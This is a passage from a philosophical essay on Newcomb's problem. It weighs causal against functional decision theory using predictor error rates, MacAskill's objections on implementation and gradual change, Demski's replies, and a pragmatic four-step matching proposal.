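If we calculate the expected error only from ordinary runs, it is 0.1 for all three. If we set the output and take the larger of e₁ and e₂, as in the expected error of Beckers and colleagues, the errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The worst-case error doesn't distinguish them, because it is 1 for all three, including the copy that would justify one-boxing.

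An experimenter would have to carry out this intervention before the predictor examines anybody, since forcing a choice afterwards can't affect the prediction. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, judges decision theories by a similar intervention, which makes a whole population follow the same theory, for example through education. He finds that in Newcomb's problem, it is crucial how much this intervention changes the prediction. One could train a randomly chosen half of the participants to one-box and the other half to two-box, then compare how often each half finds a full box.

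A causal decision theorist can accept the result of this experiment and still two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows causal decision theory would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. But once the predictor has left, the agent sees no reason to one-box. The experiment also replaces people's decision functions, whereas functional decision theorists consider what would follow if the same function had a different output.

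### A copy that fails on the present input

A model of a person can also be very accurate in general and wrong about the decision at hand. Suppose it correctly predicts the person's choice in 99 of 100 equally common decisions, and the exception is Newcomb's problem, where it always predicts the opposite of what the person chooses. One-boxing then wins nothing and two-boxing wins $1,001,000.

The model's expected error over the 100 decisions is only 0.01. Its worst-case error is 1, so it fails somewhere. But a model that was perfect on Newcomb's problem and always wrong about the person's lunch order would also have a worst-case error of 1. To decide how many boxes to take, one needs to know e₁ and e₂ for the present input.

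If the person knows that the model fails on one of the 100 decisions but not which one, the average error is enough for making the decision. The chance that the model fails here is 1 percent, so one-boxing is still worth $990,000 on this way of calculating. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing participants know about themselves should change how likely they think the forecast is to be right, given their choice.

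Neal shows how easily the condition can fail with a new philosophy student who used to be a military intelligence officer. The predictor may be 99 percent accurate for philosophy students without any skill at predicting those with such an unusual background. If the student believes this, the 99 percent doesn't apply to her. Neal adds that it is harder for people to believe they are exceptions when the predictor is right 99.99 percent of the time, because so few can be.

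### Is there a fact about which function the predictor runs?

All these calculations assume that the predictor either runs the agent's function or doesn't. MacAskill argues that no fact beyond how we interpret its symbols determines which. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if people in the foreign country use it to mark positive numbers. Likewise, whether a predictor's simulation counts as running the agent's function would depend on how its symbols are read, and functional decision theory would recommend one-boxing if the simulation counts and two-boxing if it doesn't.

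Philosophers who study implementation have tried to rule out arbitrary readings of physical processes, as in the debate about the broken calculator. But MacAskill notes that on most accounts, one physical process can still run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its decision too.

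Defenders of functional decision theory reply that the minus sign doesn't remove the dependence. Anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whether or not we say that they compute the same function. This seems right for Newcomb's problem. If a predictor wrote "two" for "one" throughout its notes but still filled the box in the same cases, e₁ and e₂ would stay the same, because we can define them by whether the box contains money.

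To find e₁ and e₂ for a particular agent, we also have to know what the box would contain if the agent's function had a different output. The output of a fixed function on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so we have to imagine that a mathematical truth is false. MacAskill objects that a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would differ from ours in far more than what two calculators show. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of worry that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, but they concede that working out such dependences from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

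Demski also calls the problem grave, but doubts that other theories avoid it. Causal decision theory needs somebody to supply the causal structure, and any theory has to deal with agents that are computer programs and can prove facts about their own choices. This reply seems only partly successful, because researchers have well-tested methods for learning what causes what, and Demski grants that those may be easier to provide than methods for learning logical dependence.

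### From a lesion to a full simulation

MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory makes the right choice depend on tiny physical differences. A process in the brain might cause people to one-box and, by a separate route, cause money to appear in the box. Under the theory, the link between one-boxing and the money is then a mere correlation, and the right choice is to two-box. If the process changes step by step until it resembles a predictor who reasons about the person, the right choice must switch to one-boxing at some step. MacAskill finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

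Demski answers that every decision theory has such switches. If one option is worth 0.999 and another 1, a slight change in their values reverses the recommendation. The formulas above support this answer if dependence comes in degrees. One-boxing is better by

responsiveness × $1,000,000 − $1,000

One-boxing is better by $100 at a responsiveness of 0.0011 and worse by $100 at 0.0009. The recommendation switches between these two values, but a person close to the threshold loses little by choosing wrongly.

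If the predictor either runs the agent's function or doesn't, with nothing in between, MacAskill's objection is much stronger. The responsiveness would then jump from 0 to 1 at some step, and one-boxing would go from $1,000 worse to $999,000 better because of a tiny physical change. Demski's answer therefore needs a measure of partial dependence, which Soares and Levinstein left to future work.

Demski gives an example of what partial dependence might look like. Suppose that 10 percent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it influenced their decisions about the boxes. For a Scot in this group, imagining a different decision may mean imagining that the whole group decides differently. The predictor goes by what most Scots do, so it might then make a different forecast. Demski thinks that 10 percent may be too few to change the forecast. But with the original prizes, a little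 more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing it would be enough to justify taking only one box.

### Looking for matches that an agent can use

A pragmatic version of functional decision theory, which appeared in July 2026, gives up the attempt to define when two algorithms are the same. An agent following it takes four steps:

1. Work out which choice causal decision theory recommends, and its expected value.
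2. Look for probable matches between the agent's own decision procedure and parts of the world. A match can rename inputs and outputs, and needs to cover only the cases that bear on the decision.
3. For each match, find the best choice, on the assumption that the matched part of the world responds to it if the match is real, and otherwise behaves as causal decision theory expects.
4. Adopt the best of these choices if it is worth more than the choice from step 1. If not, follow causal decision theory.

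The two calculators match under this proposal, because one can translate between them by adding or removing a minus sign. The US economy is not a problem until somebody finds a match with it that an agent could exploit. Engineers already use the kind of evidence needed to establish a match. A faithful simulation, or the same program on another machine, needs little checking. For an unfamiliar device, a tester looks for inputs on which it departs from the agent's procedure. If the only evidence for a predictor is its good record, randomised trials can check whether it relies on something like a gene or a nationality.

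Step 3 uses the second error model, with q as the probability that the match is real. The threshold changes slightly because Step 4 compares one-boxing with the value that causal decision theory gives to two-boxing, $1,000 + p × $1,000,000. One-boxing has the higher value if q × (1 − p) is more than 0.001. So q must be above 0.001 if the agent would otherwise expect an empty box (p = 0), and above 0.002 if it would otherwise expect an even chance of a full one (p = 0.5). If the agent is already 99.9 percent sure that the box is full, no value of q is high enough.

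The proposal allows its recommendation to change as predictors improve. It recommends two-boxing against a predictor that relies on nationality, and usually against a human who is a good judge of people. It recommends one-boxing against a full simulation. An agent that can tell whether it is in the simulation should one-box if it is and two-box if it isn't.

The advice about the perceptive human is hard to reconcile with the prizes. An agent that would otherwise expect an empty box should one-box if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the human's hunch follows its decision procedure. For a good judge of character, the probability would often be higher than that.

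The proposal weights each match by the probability that it is real, but includes no measure of how closely a rough match holds. For Newcomb's problem, e₁ + e₂ would be a natural candidate for this measure, if the agent could estimate it for the input it faces. Someone who had tested the predictor only on everyday decisions would not yet have that estimate.
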